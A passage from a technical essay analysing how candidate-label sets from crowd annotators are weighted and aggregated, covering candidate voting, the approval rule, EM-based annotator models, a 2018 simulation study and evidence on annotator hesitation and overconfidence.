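| Weight $\ln(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$ | capped | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | capped |
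| Candidate voting | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Approval rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A set of one label would get an infinite weight, so a single confident annotator would outvote any number of others. The method therefore keeps $\hat p$ between a small $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. The weight of a single label then depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 2.20, as much as two sets of two labels together. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 4.60, more than four such sets together.

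In the opening example, the two sets of three have zero weight, so $a$ wins. It would still win if a hundred annotators had each ticked $b$ and two other labels, whereas under candidate voting four such annotators would be enough for $b$ to win.

The negative weights are odder still, because an annotator who ticks four of the six labels lowers the totals of those four, which helps the two they left out. This happens because the rule is based on the assumption that annotators are as likely to miss the right label as to tick any given wrong one. On that assumption, someone who ticks at least three of the five wrong labels is also likely to miss the right one. A careful annotator who correctly rules out two labels breaks the assumption, and the rule then lowers the true label's total even though they ticked it. Even so, Allouche and colleagues got worse results on real ballots when they kept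 $\hat p$ above one half, which prevents negative weights.

A set's weight also depends on the total number of labels, because it reaches zero when the set contains half of them. If there are 100 labels, a set of two gets 4.57 and a set of three gets 3.87. This difference is proportionally smaller than under candidate voting, so when there are many labels, the rule treats small sets more like the approval rule does.

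### Learning how each annotator fills a set

The size of a candidate set is a poor guide to its reliability when annotators have different habits. Suppose one annotator ticks generously, with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.4$, and another ticks sparingly, with $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$. With six labels, the generous annotator ticks about three on average and the sparing one ticks one. Yet the factor $t(1-f)/((1-t)f)$ is 28.5 for the generous annotator and only 9 for the sparing one, so the larger sets deserve more weight. A project can measure these differences only if the same annotators label many items.

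*Crowd Learning with Candidate Labeling* (Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, 2018) estimates these habits by adapting the Dawid-Skene method to sets. The method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and estimating the annotators' probabilities. Each annotator has a separate $t$ and $f$ for items of each class. With ten labels, that is 20 numbers per annotator, compared with 90 in a full confusion matrix. Fewer numbers are needed because the method assumes that an annotator is equally likely to tick any of the wrong labels.

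The method follows the steps of Dawid and Skene, but uses candidate sets instead of single answers. Its first guess comes from the candidate voting totals, with some random variation. For items that currently count as class $c$, $t$ is the share on which the annotator ticked $c$, and $f$ is the average share of wrong labels they ticked. When the method judges an item again, it also takes into account how common each label is overall. It stops once the average estimates change by less than 5%.

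The result can depend on the starting point, so the method runs from 30 different starts and keeps the solution with the highest likelihood. The published formula for $f$ divides by $r$ labels per item, although only $r-1$ can be wrong, so with ten labels the estimate is a tenth too small.

In the opening example, either $a$ or $b$ can be more likely, depending on the annotators' learned habits. If $\{a\}$ comes from the sparing annotator and the other two sets come from generous ones, $b$ is about 90 times as likely as $a$. If $\{a\}$ instead comes from an expert with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, and the other sets come from two weak annotators with $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, $a$ is about 370 times as likely as $b$.

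Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues knew of no public dataset of candidate sets from a crowd, so they tested the method on simulated annotators. Between 4 and 10 of them labelled up to 400 items, mostly with 5 to 20 possible labels. In the low-expertise setting, they drew each $t$ at random between 0.5 and 0.7 and each $f$ between 0.3 and 0.5. In the mixed setting, $t$ could be as high as 1 and $f$ as low as 0, so some annotators were experts on some classes. The comparison included candidate voting, the approval rule and a benchmark that used the true values of $t$ and $f$.

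The method was more accurate than both simple rules in most settings, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the number of annotators shrank. With mixed expertise and ten labels, it did as well as the benchmark, which uses everyone's true habits. It was barely more accurate than the simple rules when expertise was low and there were many classes relative to the number of items. In one low-expertise case with 100 items, accuracy declined during the later rounds. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues suggest overfitting, since the method had to estimate 20 numbers from each annotator's 100 sets.

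These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulation generated its sets from the same model that the method assumes. Real annotators don't tick all wrong labels equally often, since a person looking at a leopard is more likely to add "jaguar" than "zebra". The simulated sets were also large, with an average of 4.2 labels out of ten in the low-expertise setting and 3.0 in the mixed one, while the Mechanical Turk workers in Wang and colleagues' study ticked about 1.4 of ten. *Machine learning from crowds using candidate set-based labelling* (Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, 2022) later proposed a new annotator model and reported an advantage over single labels, but that comparison does not settle how to weight the sets.

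### When smaller sets are less reliable

Candidate voting and the precision rule both assume that smaller sets are more reliable. Allouche and colleagues identify two situations in which this assumption fails. One is when the annotators who know least are the most confident. Suppose three experts each tick cheetah and leopard for a blurred photograph of a cheetah, while two novices confidently tick only jaguar. Candidate voting elects jaguar with 2 votes, against 1.5 each for cheetah and leopard. The approval rule gives cheetah and leopard three votes each, so the true label ties for first.

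The other situation is when annotators answer untruthfully. An annotator who has no idea may tick one label at random to finish quickly, and their set looks the same as an expert's. Some annotators may also have a reason to hide their doubts. In *Size Approval Voting Rules*, Bardal (2023) found that many rules of this family are particularly vulnerable to bullet voting, where a voter gives all their support to one option. Adding a second label halves the support for the first under candidate voting, while under the approval rule it leaves that support unchanged but helps a rival. Annotators usually have no stake in which label wins unless their pay depends on agreeing with the winner, so the payment scheme can matter as much as the weights.

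Expectation-maximisation can learn to give less weight to a confident novice, provided that the crowd is mostly right. But its starting estimate comes from candidate voting. If overconfident annotators dominate the vote totals, it may learn to give less weight to the experts instead. The same feedback loop affects reliability weights for single labels.

A project can test the premise on items whose true labels it already knows. Let $q_k$ be the share of sets of size $k$ that contain the true label. If the noise treats all labels alike and annotators of the same set size are equally reliable, the likelihood argument gives the weight

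$$w_k = \ln\left(\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}\cdot\frac{r-k}{k}\right)$$

The factor $(r-k)/k$ corrects for larger sets being more likely to contain the true label by chance. A set drawn at random has $q_k = k/r$ and gets a weight of zero.

Suppose there are six labels and single-label sets are right half the time, so that $w_1 = \ln 5 = 1.61$. If sets of three contain the true label 63% of the time, each should get a third of that weight, as in candidate voting. If they contain it 83% of the time, each should get the same weight as a single label, as under the approval rule. In the opening example, $b$ should win if sets of three contain the true label more than 69% of the time, because two of them then outweigh one single label.

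When sets of three contain the truth more than 83% of the time, they should get more weight than single labels, which no rule in Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz's family allows. Overconfidence can have the same effect by making single labels less accurate, even if the larger sets are no better than before. If bluffing and careless annotators bring the accuracy of single labels down to 30%, the weight of those labels falls to 0.76, while sets of three that contain the truth 80% of the time should get 1.39.

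## The 2018 simulation of full and candidate voting

For a project with a fixed budget, candidate sets are worth having if a few of them can replace many single labels. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues tried to measure how many in the 2018 preprint that introduced candidate voting, which they first posted under the title *Weak labeling for crowd learning*. They expected candidate voting to be at least as accurate as full voting when annotators are few, and they divided this claim into four hypotheses:

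1. Candidate voting needs no more annotators than full voting to reach the same error or a lower one.
2. The harder the items, the more annotators full labelling needs to match candidate labelling.
3. The difference in error between the two schemes grows with the number of possible labels.
4. The difference in error also grows as annotators become more hesitant.

The second hypothesis is about the number of annotators, while the third and fourth are about error rates. These measures can give different impressions. If adding annotators barely reduces the error of full voting, a very small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of annotators.

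### How the simulation works

For each item, a computer carried out four steps:

1. Draw a difficulty distribution $d(c)$ over the $r$ labels. The label with the highest probability becomes the true label $c^*$.
2. For each of the $l$ annotators, draw a belief $b(c)$, which is a second distribution over the same labels, centred on $d(c)$.
3. Draw $s$ labels from each annotator's belief, allowing repeats. The different labels among them form the candidate set. With $s = 1$ the set is always a single label, which is full labelling.
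4. Combine the sets by candidate voting and compare the winner with $c^*$.

The first two steps need random lists of probabilities that add up to 1, which the Dirichlet distribution produces. It has one positive parameter for each label, and a label's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. The larger that sum, the closer each draw stays to the average.

Every label has the same parameter, $\alpha$, in the difficulty distribution. The labels are equally likely on average, but a single draw can be very uneven. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a few labels usually have most of the probability, which makes the item fairly easy. At $\alpha = 10$, the labels have nearly equal probabilities, so the item is hard.

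For an annotator's belief, the parameter of label $c$ is $\beta_0\,d(c)$. These parameters add up to $\beta_0$, which measures hesitation. When $\beta_0$ is near zero, an annotator puts almost all their belief on one label, possibly the wrong one. When it is large, the belief is close to $d(c)$. For an item with $d = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and a set-size cap of $s = 2$, the two draws give the same label 69% of the time at $\beta_0 = 1$, 50% at $\beta_0 = 4$ and 42% at $\beta_0 = 16$, so hesitant annotators return two labels more often.

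Hesitation has no such effect on single labels. Because the beliefs average to $d(c)$, an annotator who gives one label answers $c$ with probability $d(c)$, whatever the value of $\beta_0$. The annotators also answer independently once the item's difficulty is fixed. Full voting in the simulation is therefore the process List and Goodin analysed, in which votes are drawn independently from a difficulty distribution.

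Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues simulated 500 items in each setting and repeated the labelling 100 times for every item, so each error rate is the share of 50,000 votes in which the true label lost. The repetitions also let them separate squared bias from variance.

### Five sets against ten or more single labels

In the main comparison, $\beta_0$ was 4 and there were up to 20 annotators. Candidate voting consistently had a lower error than full voting, as the first hypothesis predicts. The last column below shows how many annotators giving single labels it took to do as well as five annotators giving candidate sets. The percentages are the average values of $d(c)$ for the true label and the most likely wrong label, derived from the Dirichlet distribution.

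| Items | Labels | True label | Closest rival | Single labels that match five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 8 | 43% | 23% | at least 10 |
| Easy ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 32 | 18% | 12% | 15 |
| Hard ($\alpha = 10$) | 32 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 20 |

The preprint is inconsistent about the number of possible labels in these settings. In one passage, the easy setting that needed 15 single labels has 8 possible labels, and the one that needed only 10 has 32. The set-size caps imply the reverse, and the table above follows the caps. On the hard items, for example, the caps were 6, 11 and 16. The study kept its caps to about half the number of possible labels or less, so there must have been 32. The results also fit the third hypothesis only on this reading, because otherwise the advantage of sets would shrink as the number of possible labels grew.

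With 32 labels, five candidate sets matched 15 single labels on easy items and 20 on hard ones, which agrees with the second hypothesis. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues also report that four sets matched 20 single labels on hard items and fewer than 15 on easy ones. Four and five sets thus both appear to be worth about 20 single labels on hard items. These figures are rough because they are read from an almost flat curve and 20 was the largest group in the simulation.

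The evidence for the third hypothesis is harder to interpret. With easy items, going from 8 labels to 32 raised the number of matching single labels from 10 to 15. But $\alpha$ stayed the same, so the longer list also made each item harder, lowering the average probability of the true label from 43% to 18%. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a longer list from that of greater difficulty. The simulation could have separated them by keeping the true label's probability constant and spreading the rest over more wrong labels.

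To test the fourth hypothesis, Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues used eight annotators and 32 labels, and varied $\beta_0$ at three levels of difficulty. As hesitation rose, candidate voting's error fell noticeably, while full voting's stayed about the same. But when items were easy and annotators were extremely hesitant, candidate voting's error rose again because the candidate sets tended to contain the same few labels, which led to ties.

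On hard items, five candidate sets were as accurate as twenty single labels, but both were wrong on about nine items in ten, so no project could use either result. A single label is right 5.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a random guess among 32 labels, and twenty raise this to only about 10%. On average, annotators choose the true label only about 0.6 percentage points more often than the most common wrong one. With a lead that small, it would take some 3,000 single labels for the expected lead in votes to be as large as its typical random variation.

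The easy items give a more useful comparison, but even for these items, fewer than one in five single answers are correct when there are 32 labels. The setting with 8 labels is the closest to an ordinary labelling task. Sets had their smallest advantage there, with each set worth about two single labels.

### Difficulties from real datasets

A second set of simulations took its difficulty distributions from five public datasets. Their items include patches of outdoor photographs ("segment"), printed capital letters ("letter"), handwritten digits ("mnist"), spoken vowels ("vowel") and heart recordings ("arrhythmia"). Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Random Forest on each one. This is a classifier that combines many decision trees, and it gives every item a probability $p(c)$ for each label. They then mixed these probabilities in equal parts with a uniform distribution:

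$$d(c) = \frac{1}{2}\,p(c) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{r}$$

As before, the annotators drew their beliefs around $d(c)$ and their sets from those beliefs. But the true label was now the one recorded in the dataset, which is not always the most likely label in $d(c)$.

The classifier's own mistakes therefore limit how low the error can go. Adding the same amount to every label doesn't change their order, so whenever the Random Forest ranks a wrong label first, that label is also the simulated annotators' most likely answer, and more votes make it more likely to win. As the number of annotators grows, the error of full voting approaches the classifier's error. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues treat the classifier's error as a lower bound for both schemes, and none of their results fell below it.

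With four annotators and the smaller of the two set-size caps for each dataset, the error rates were as follows:

| Dataset | Labels | Classifier's error | Single labels | Sets, $\beta_0 = 1$ | Sets, $\beta_0 = 4$ | Sets, $\beta_0 = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| segment ($s = 2$) | 7 | 0.026 | 0.27 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| letter ($s = 3$) | 26 | 0.059 | 0.38 | 0.235 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| mnist ($s = 3$) | 10 | 0.056 | 0.37 | 0.280 | 0.218 | 0.181 |
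| vowel ($s = 3$) | 11 | 0.353 | 0.64 | 0.585 | 0.543 | 0.517 |
| arrhythmia ($s = 4$) | 13 | 0.334 | 0.62 | 0.551 | 0.496 | 0.466 |

Single labels need only one column because their error hardly changed with $\beta_0$. On "segment", for example, the error was 0.266, 0.267 and 0.264 at the three levels of hesitation. These small differences are random variation.

Candidate sets reduced the error in every row, but by very different amounts. On "letter" at $\beta_0 = 4$, single labels had an error 0.318 above the classifier's, and sets removed about three quarters of that excess. On "arrhythmia" they removed a little over two fifths. The error with sets on "arrhythmia" is still close to one half, and most of it comes from the classifier, which is wrong on a third of the items.

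Raising the cap usually lowered the error further. On "segment", going from 2 to 3 lowered the three errors to 0.183, 0.128 and 0.099. The exception was "letter" with eight very hesitant annotators, where going from 3 draws to 5 raised the error from 0.083 to 0.085.

The same simulations compared letting four annotators give sets with doubling the number of annotators and collecting single labels. When annotators were obstinate ($\beta_0 = 1$), eight single labels had a lower error than four sets in all five datasets, even with the larger cap. With the larger cap and $\beta_0 = 4$, four sets had a lower error in every dataset except "segment", where the two errors were almost equal at 0.128 and 0.124. At $\beta_0 = 16$, four sets did better in all five. A project choosing between more annotators and sets would therefore need to know how hesitant its annotators are.

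Some of the preprint's commentary doesn't match its table of results. The text mentions an exception on "segment", where sets did worse than single labels, but the table shows no such exception. The text also discusses 7 and 13 draws for "letter", whereas the table lists 3 and 5. These mismatches may be left over from an earlier set of runs. The figures above come from the table.

Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that the real datasets do not test the second and third hypotheses. The classifier determines how difficult the items are, and datasets with different numbers of labels differ in many other ways.

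### How the design affects the comparison

These simulations all drew candidate sets at random instead of collecting them from people. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues had prepared an experiment in which crowd workers would name the breeds of dogs, and *WhichDog* (2022) later made such data public. Until then, the evidence for candidate voting depended on how well a random draw imitates a person's choice.

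The simulation imitates human annotators least well when they give single labels. A person who thinks that an animal is 60% likely to be a cheetah would normally answer "cheetah". A simulated annotator with that belief draws an answer at random and names some other animal 40% of the time. This makes full voting look worse than it would if annotators gave their favourite label, and the difference grows as annotators become more hesitant. On the item with $d = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, a single draw is right half the time at every $\beta_0$. At $\beta_0 = 16$, however, the true label is the favourite of more than three quarters of the annotators. At extremely high values of $\beta_0$ it is everyone's favourite, so one annotator would be enough if they gave their favourite label.

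Hesitation therefore leaves full voting unchanged only because of how the simulation draws answers. If annotators named their favourite label, full voting would also improve as $\beta_0$ rose, and the advantage of sets would be smaller than the fourth hypothesis suggests. The main comparison would probably change less, because at $\beta_0 = 4$ an annotator's favourite is less closely tied to the true label, especially with 32 labels.

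The candidate sets are also artificial, because they are built from random draws. Suppose an annotator gives three labels the beliefs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $s = 2$. The set leaves out their favourite with probability 0.16, since both draws may land on the other two labels. A real annotator who could choose two labels would be unlikely to leave out their favourite, so in this respect the design makes candidate sets look worse than they might be. But it also produces sets that few people would have the patience to fill in. On the hard items with 32 labels, $\beta_0 = 4$ and 16 draws, an average set contains about six labels, and only about a third of the sets include the true one. Comparing methods by the number of annotators assumes that giving a set of six labels takes no more effort than giving a single label. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues leave open whether sets take more effort.

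Defining the true label as the most likely answer in $d(c)$ favors both schemes. No item in the artificial data is misleading, so full voting with a large enough crowd would be right on every item. The definition is questionable on the hard items, where the true label is whichever of 32 nearly equally likely labels came out slightly ahead in a random draw. A photograph of a rare dog is hard for a different reason. It has a definite breed, which experts may recognise, but most other people choose a more familiar one. The simulations with real datasets are more realistic in this respect because the classifier is sometimes confidently wrong.

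The uniform half of the mixture in those simulations makes every item noisy, including those on which the classifier is certain. The probability that a single answer is right is at most $1/2 + 1/(2r)$, which is 57% for "segment" and 52% for "letter". The Random Forest mislabels 2.6% of the items in "segment", but an annotator modelled on it gets at least 43% of single answers wrong. Both voting schemes therefore have a lot of error to remove, and extra votes can easily remove most of it.

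The uniform half also spreads that noise evenly over all the labels, so it makes an annotator as likely to hesitate between "O" and "T" as between "O" and "Q". The wrong labels then seldom recur from set to set, which favors candidate voting, as in the cheetah example. People, however, tend to hesitate over the same look-alikes. The classifier's half of the mixture includes some of these confusions, but the uniform half dilutes them. The gains in the table are therefore probably larger than they would be with realistic doubts.

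Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues gave all the simulated annotators the same reliability so that differences in reliability would not obscure the effect of the candidate sets. On any given item, every annotator has the same chance of giving the right single answer. Some annotators return smaller sets than others by chance, not because they know more about the subject.

Candidate voting gives more weight to smaller sets. Beñaran-Muñoz's plan for a doctoral thesis, *On the Study of Crowdsourced Labeled Data and Annotators* (2018), justifies this by assuming that confident annotators are also more expert. The simulation included neither experts nor confident novices, so it cannot test that assumption. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues did vary reliability when they tested their expectation-maximisation method, but that test had no comparison group limited to single labels.

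## Why hesitation helps candidate voting

In the 2018 simulation by Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues, candidate voting became more accurate as annotators became more hesitant, while full voting's accuracy stayed the same. They report this pattern without deriving it, but it follows from their model's rules with a little algebra, which also gives the size of the gain and the cases where it disappears.

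### What hesitation is

Hesitation is the spread of one annotator's belief over the possible labels of one item. A convenient measure is the chance that two labels drawn from the same belief $b$ differ, which is $1-\sum_c b(c)^2$. This is zero for an annotator who puts all their belief on one label. In the model, its average over annotators is

$$\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_0+1}\left(1-\sum_c d(c)^2\right)$$

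The quantity in brackets is the chance that two annotators give different single answers, and it depends only on the item's difficulty distribution. The fraction in front of it is the share of this disagreement that already exists within one person. This share is 50% at $\beta_0 = 1$, 80% at $\beta_0 = 4$ and 94% at $\beta_0 = 16$. The rest comes from people having different beliefs.

Suppose a photograph of a cheetah has $d = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ for cheetah, leopard and jaguar. When $\beta_0$ is close to zero, the annotators disagree without hesitating: half are sure that the animal is a cheetah, 30% that it is a leopard and 20% that it is a jaguar. When $\beta_0$ is extremely large, every annotator assigns probability 0.5 to cheetah, 0.3 to leopard and 0.2 to jaguar. They all hesitate and hold the same opinion, although the item is just as difficult as in the first case.

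Skill is separate from hesitation. It is how much of an annotator's belief falls on the true label. An expert who has correctly narrowed an animal down to cheetah or leopard is skilled but still hesitates, while a novice who is wrongly certain that it is a jaguar has no hesitation and no skill. The simulation leaves out differences in skill.

Single labels cannot distinguish the crowd of confident people from the hesitant one, because in both a random annotator answers "cheetah" half the time. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) addresses this by asking each person for their own probabilities, with no restriction on how they divide their belief. A candidate set takes less effort and gives part of the same information. It shows which labels an annotator considers possible but not how likely they find each one.

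Full voting uses only single labels, so it cannot take hesitation into account. Its error rates stay flat in the simulation because of the design, so they are not evidence that hesitant people label as well as confident ones.

### A set of two draws is two votes

With a set-size cap of $s = 2$, each annotator draws two labels from their belief. If both draws are "cheetah", the set is {cheetah} and cheetah gets one vote. If the draws are "cheetah" and "leopard", each gets half a vote. In both cases, the result is the average of two single-label votes. Candidate voting among $l$ annotators is therefore the same as full voting on $2l$ labels, two from each person.

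The second label adds less if it tends to repeat the first. After an annotator has drawn label $c$, the chance that their second draw is $x$ is

$$\frac{\beta_0\,d(x)+\mathbb{1}(x=c)}{\beta_0+1}$$

This is the same as copying the first draw with probability $1/(\beta_0+1)$ and otherwise taking a fresh draw from $d$. The correlation between the two draws is therefore $\rho = 1/(\beta_0+1)$. With unlimited hesitation, $\rho$ is zero, so $l$ annotators giving sets are exactly as accurate as $2l$ annotators giving single labels.

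For the cheetah photograph, two annotators giving single labels are wrong half the time. If they give sets, their error is 0.46 at $\beta_0 = 1$ and 0.43 at $\beta_0 = 4$. With unlimited hesitation it is 0.41, the same as with four single labels. A set of two draws does not help when there is only one annotator, because the random tie-break picks one of the two labels.

The formula for the effective number of votes turns the correlation into a value for each annotator:

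$$\frac{2}{1+\rho} = \frac{2(\beta_0+1)}{\beta_0+2}$$

This correlation exists only between the same person's two draws, unlike the shared errors that limit a large crowd, so the effective number of votes keeps growing in proportion to the number of annotators.

The image patches in "segment" allow a check, because this was the one real dataset with a cap of two. Four single labels had an error of about 0.266 and eight had an error of about 0.124. If the error falls by the same percentage with each vote in between, the predictions for four annotators giving sets are:

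| | $\beta_0 = 1$ | $\beta_0 = 4$ | $\beta_0 = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes per annotator | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| Effective votes from four annotators | 5.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Predicted error | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| Error in the simulation | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.135 |

The prediction is almost exact, so extra draws account for nearly all of the gain on this dataset. At $\beta_0 = 16$, four annotators come close to the accuracy of eight because each supplies nearly two independent votes. Whether candidate sets would save money in a real project depends on whether a person's second candidate is as informative as it is in the model.

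### Larger sets and ties

With three or more draws, the set loses information about how often each label was drawn. An annotator who draws cheetah, cheetah and leopard returns {cheetah, leopard}, which gives each animal half a vote. Counting the draws separately would give cheetah two thirds of a vote. With more draws, the set more often includes all the likely labels, and the scores become flatter.

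With unlimited hesitation, four annotators looking at the cheetah photograph have these errors:

| Draws per annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draw counts as a vote | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | about 0.1 |
| Candidate voting | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

A third draw still helps, though less than a full extra vote would. With eight draws, candidate voting is worse than full voting because about 94% of the sets contain both cheetah and leopard. In 78% of votes, all four sets contain both, so the two animals tie, often with jaguar as well, and the winner is chosen at random.

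Eight draws from three labels is an extreme case, but the same thing can happen with a long list if only a few of its labels are plausible. Suppose there are 32 labels, the true one has probability 0.6, one rival has 0.35 and the others share the rest. With 16 draws and unlimited hesitation, virtually every set contains both leading labels. A vote among eight annotators is then right about half the time, compared with about 77% with single labels. This is why very hesitant annotators raised the error on easy items in the simulation. On hard items, 16 draws cannot cover 32 almost equally likely labels, so the sets still differ from person to person.

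Flattened scores may also explain why a higher cap slightly raised the error on "letter" when annotators were very hesitant. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues suggest "a little overfitting" as the cause, but candidate voting fits nothing to the data.

Larger sets can still be worth more than two votes each. If all $s$ draws counted separately, an annotator would be worth $s/(1+(s-1)\rho)$ votes, which approaches $1/\rho = \beta_0+1$ as $s$ grows. At $\beta_0 = 4$ this limit is five, consistent with the main comparison, where each set was worth two to four single labels.

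### What happens with many annotators

As the crowd grows, both schemes choose the label with the highest $d(c)$. With two draws per person, the average candidate scores equal $d(c)$, as do the vote shares under full voting. With more draws, the scores are flatter but their order stays the same, because a set that contains the more likely of two labels and not the other is always more probable than the same set with those two labels swapped.

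As more annotators vote, the difference in error between the schemes therefore shrinks towards zero, but candidate voting still needs proportionally fewer people to reach any given error. With unlimited hesitation and two draws each, it needs half as many as full voting. At $\beta_0 = 4$, full voting needs roughly 1.67 times as many people as candidate voting. On the cheetah photograph, four people giving sets have an error 9 percentage points lower than four people giving single labels. From List and Goodin's figures, which count ties as failures, the difference is about 5 points with 51 people and about 1 point with 101.

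A project that can afford a hundred annotators per item therefore has little accuracy to gain from candidate sets, though using them could still save money by reducing the number of annotators needed. If the crowd's most common answer is wrong, both schemes converge on that answer.

### What a second answer from one person adds

The psychology paper *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) confirmed that the average of one person's two guesses at the same question tends to be more accurate than a single guess. This was true whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later.

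Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, tested the same idea on a labelling task. They asked 113 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, using a six-point scale that also recorded confidence. Everyone judged the same 80 pairs three times in one session. The accuracy of the averaged judgements was:

| Judgements averaged | From one person | From different people |
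|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Two judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.69, against 0.54 for two different people. The 0.54 reflects what everyone sees in the photographs. Removing this shared part leaves a correlation of $(0.69-0.54)/(1-0.54) \approx 0.33$ within one person on a given item. In the model, $\rho = 0.33$ corresponds to $\beta_0 \approx 2$, which makes two judgements from one person worth about 1.5 votes and three worth about 1.8. Linear interpolation between the results for one and two people then gives predicted accuracies of 83.4% for two judgements and 84.3% for three, slightly above the observed 82.8% and 84.0%.

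Other studies point to even less hesitation. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that averaging many estimates from one person is rarely better than averaging two from different people. Since unlimited draws from one person are worth $\beta_0+1$ votes, this suggests a $\beta_0$ of about 1. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012), the correlation between one person's decisions a week apart was 0.63, and the correlation between two people's decisions was 0.02, which would put $\beta_0$ near 0.6.

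These three estimates are rough conversions from tasks with two options or numerical answers, and people may remember what they answered before. Someone who ticks two labels at once may also reveal more than someone who answers twice. Still, all three are below the simulation's middle setting of $\beta_0 = 4$. When $\beta_0$ is between 0.6 and 2, a set of two draws is worth about 1.2 to 1.5 single labels.

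### Whether doubt is centred on the truth

The model also assumes that annotators' beliefs are centred on $d$, and in the artificial data the true label is always the most likely one in $d$. An annotator's second candidate is therefore more likely to be the true label than any particular wrong label. Real annotators' beliefs may instead be centred on a common mistake.

Even a one-label set depends on this assumption. For the cheetah photograph at $\beta_0 = 4$, a single answer is right 50% of the time, but a one-label set from two draws is right 60% of the time because draws agree more often on a common label. If the animal were a leopard and $d$ stayed the same, a single answer would be right 30% of the time and a one-label set only 26%. In the model, confidence therefore follows the popular answer, even when it is wrong.

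Koriat found the same pattern in people. In his explanation, which resembles the simulation, people sample considerations from a largely shared pool and feel confident when the samples agree. He asked participants which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included many items that most people get wrong. Afterwards he paired the participants and took the more confident partner's answer on each item.

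| | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate member of the pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident answer on each item | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Less confident answer on each item | not given | 31.9% |

On misleading items, the less confident answer was more often correct. Koriat's tasks had only two options, so candidate sets would not have changed the winner. But with three or more labels, candidate voting would favour the common mistake in the same way, because it gives a single candidate twice the weight of each candidate in a pair.

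How often this matters depends on how common misleading items are. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared the winning label's share of the votes with its accuracy in 39 datasets labelled by people. The share generally understated the accuracy, so a label with 70% of the votes was usually right more than 70% of the time. The average calibration error was about 12 percentage points. This supports the assumption for typical items, but an average can hide a group of items on which most people are wrong.

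Evidence from actual candidate sets is more limited. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits in an image. One version of their scoring worked like candidate voting, splitting one vote per person equally among the digits marked "yes" or "unsure". The leading label differed from the original for about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits and 33% of artificially ambiguous ones. The 3% figure is reassuring because the original label was the digit the writer meant to write. The 33% figure is harder to interpret because a computer model supplied those original labels and may have been wrong.

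Candidate voting also works best if people hesitate when they are likely to be wrong. Many studies find a hard-easy effect, in which people are too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found this effect among nurses, who were also worse at telling their correct judgements from their incorrect ones when the task was difficult. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* also found a marked hard-easy effect. Annotators with this tendency would name too few labels on hard items, where a second candidate is most useful, and too many on easy ones, where an extra label may create a tie.

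Overconfidence depends on more than difficulty. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* compared general-knowledge questions with three reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants did about equally well on both, but they underestimated their score on the general-knowledge questions (average guess 5.9 out of 10, true average 6.6) and overestimated it on the reasoning problems (average guess 2.4 out of 3, true average 1.9). Items with a tempting wrong answer may therefore produce confident mistakes rather than large candidate sets.

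Part of the hard-easy effect may be statistical. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* shows that it can appear when the experimenter sorts trials by a difficulty that the participant cannot see. Suppose a person is right on 90% of easy items and 60% of hard ones but cannot tell them apart. Always reporting 75% confidence would be correct on average but would look too low on the easy items and too high on the hard ones. This person would not be biased, but their candidate sets would still be no larger on the hard items, so candidate voting would not benefit. However, people can detect some difficulty. In Pavlovic and colleagues' study, an average of 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit in an ordinary image, compared with 42% in an ambiguous one.

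Asking annotators for numerical confidence could show how much weight a second candidate deserves, but the evidence is mixed. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected second choices for tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and used them to train a classifier. When the weight was divided between the two choices according to each annotator's stated confidence, adding second choices raised the classifier's score from 73.7 to 74.5 out of 100. With a fixed split of 0.7 and 0.3, adding them lowered the score from 71.0 to 70.7. Both changes are small, and the results varied considerably between test runs. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017) found that confidence reports did not improve a weighted vote when workers could skip questions, and sometimes made it worse. It recommends letting unsure workers skip without asking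 the others how confident they are.

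## Which labelling errors more annotators remove

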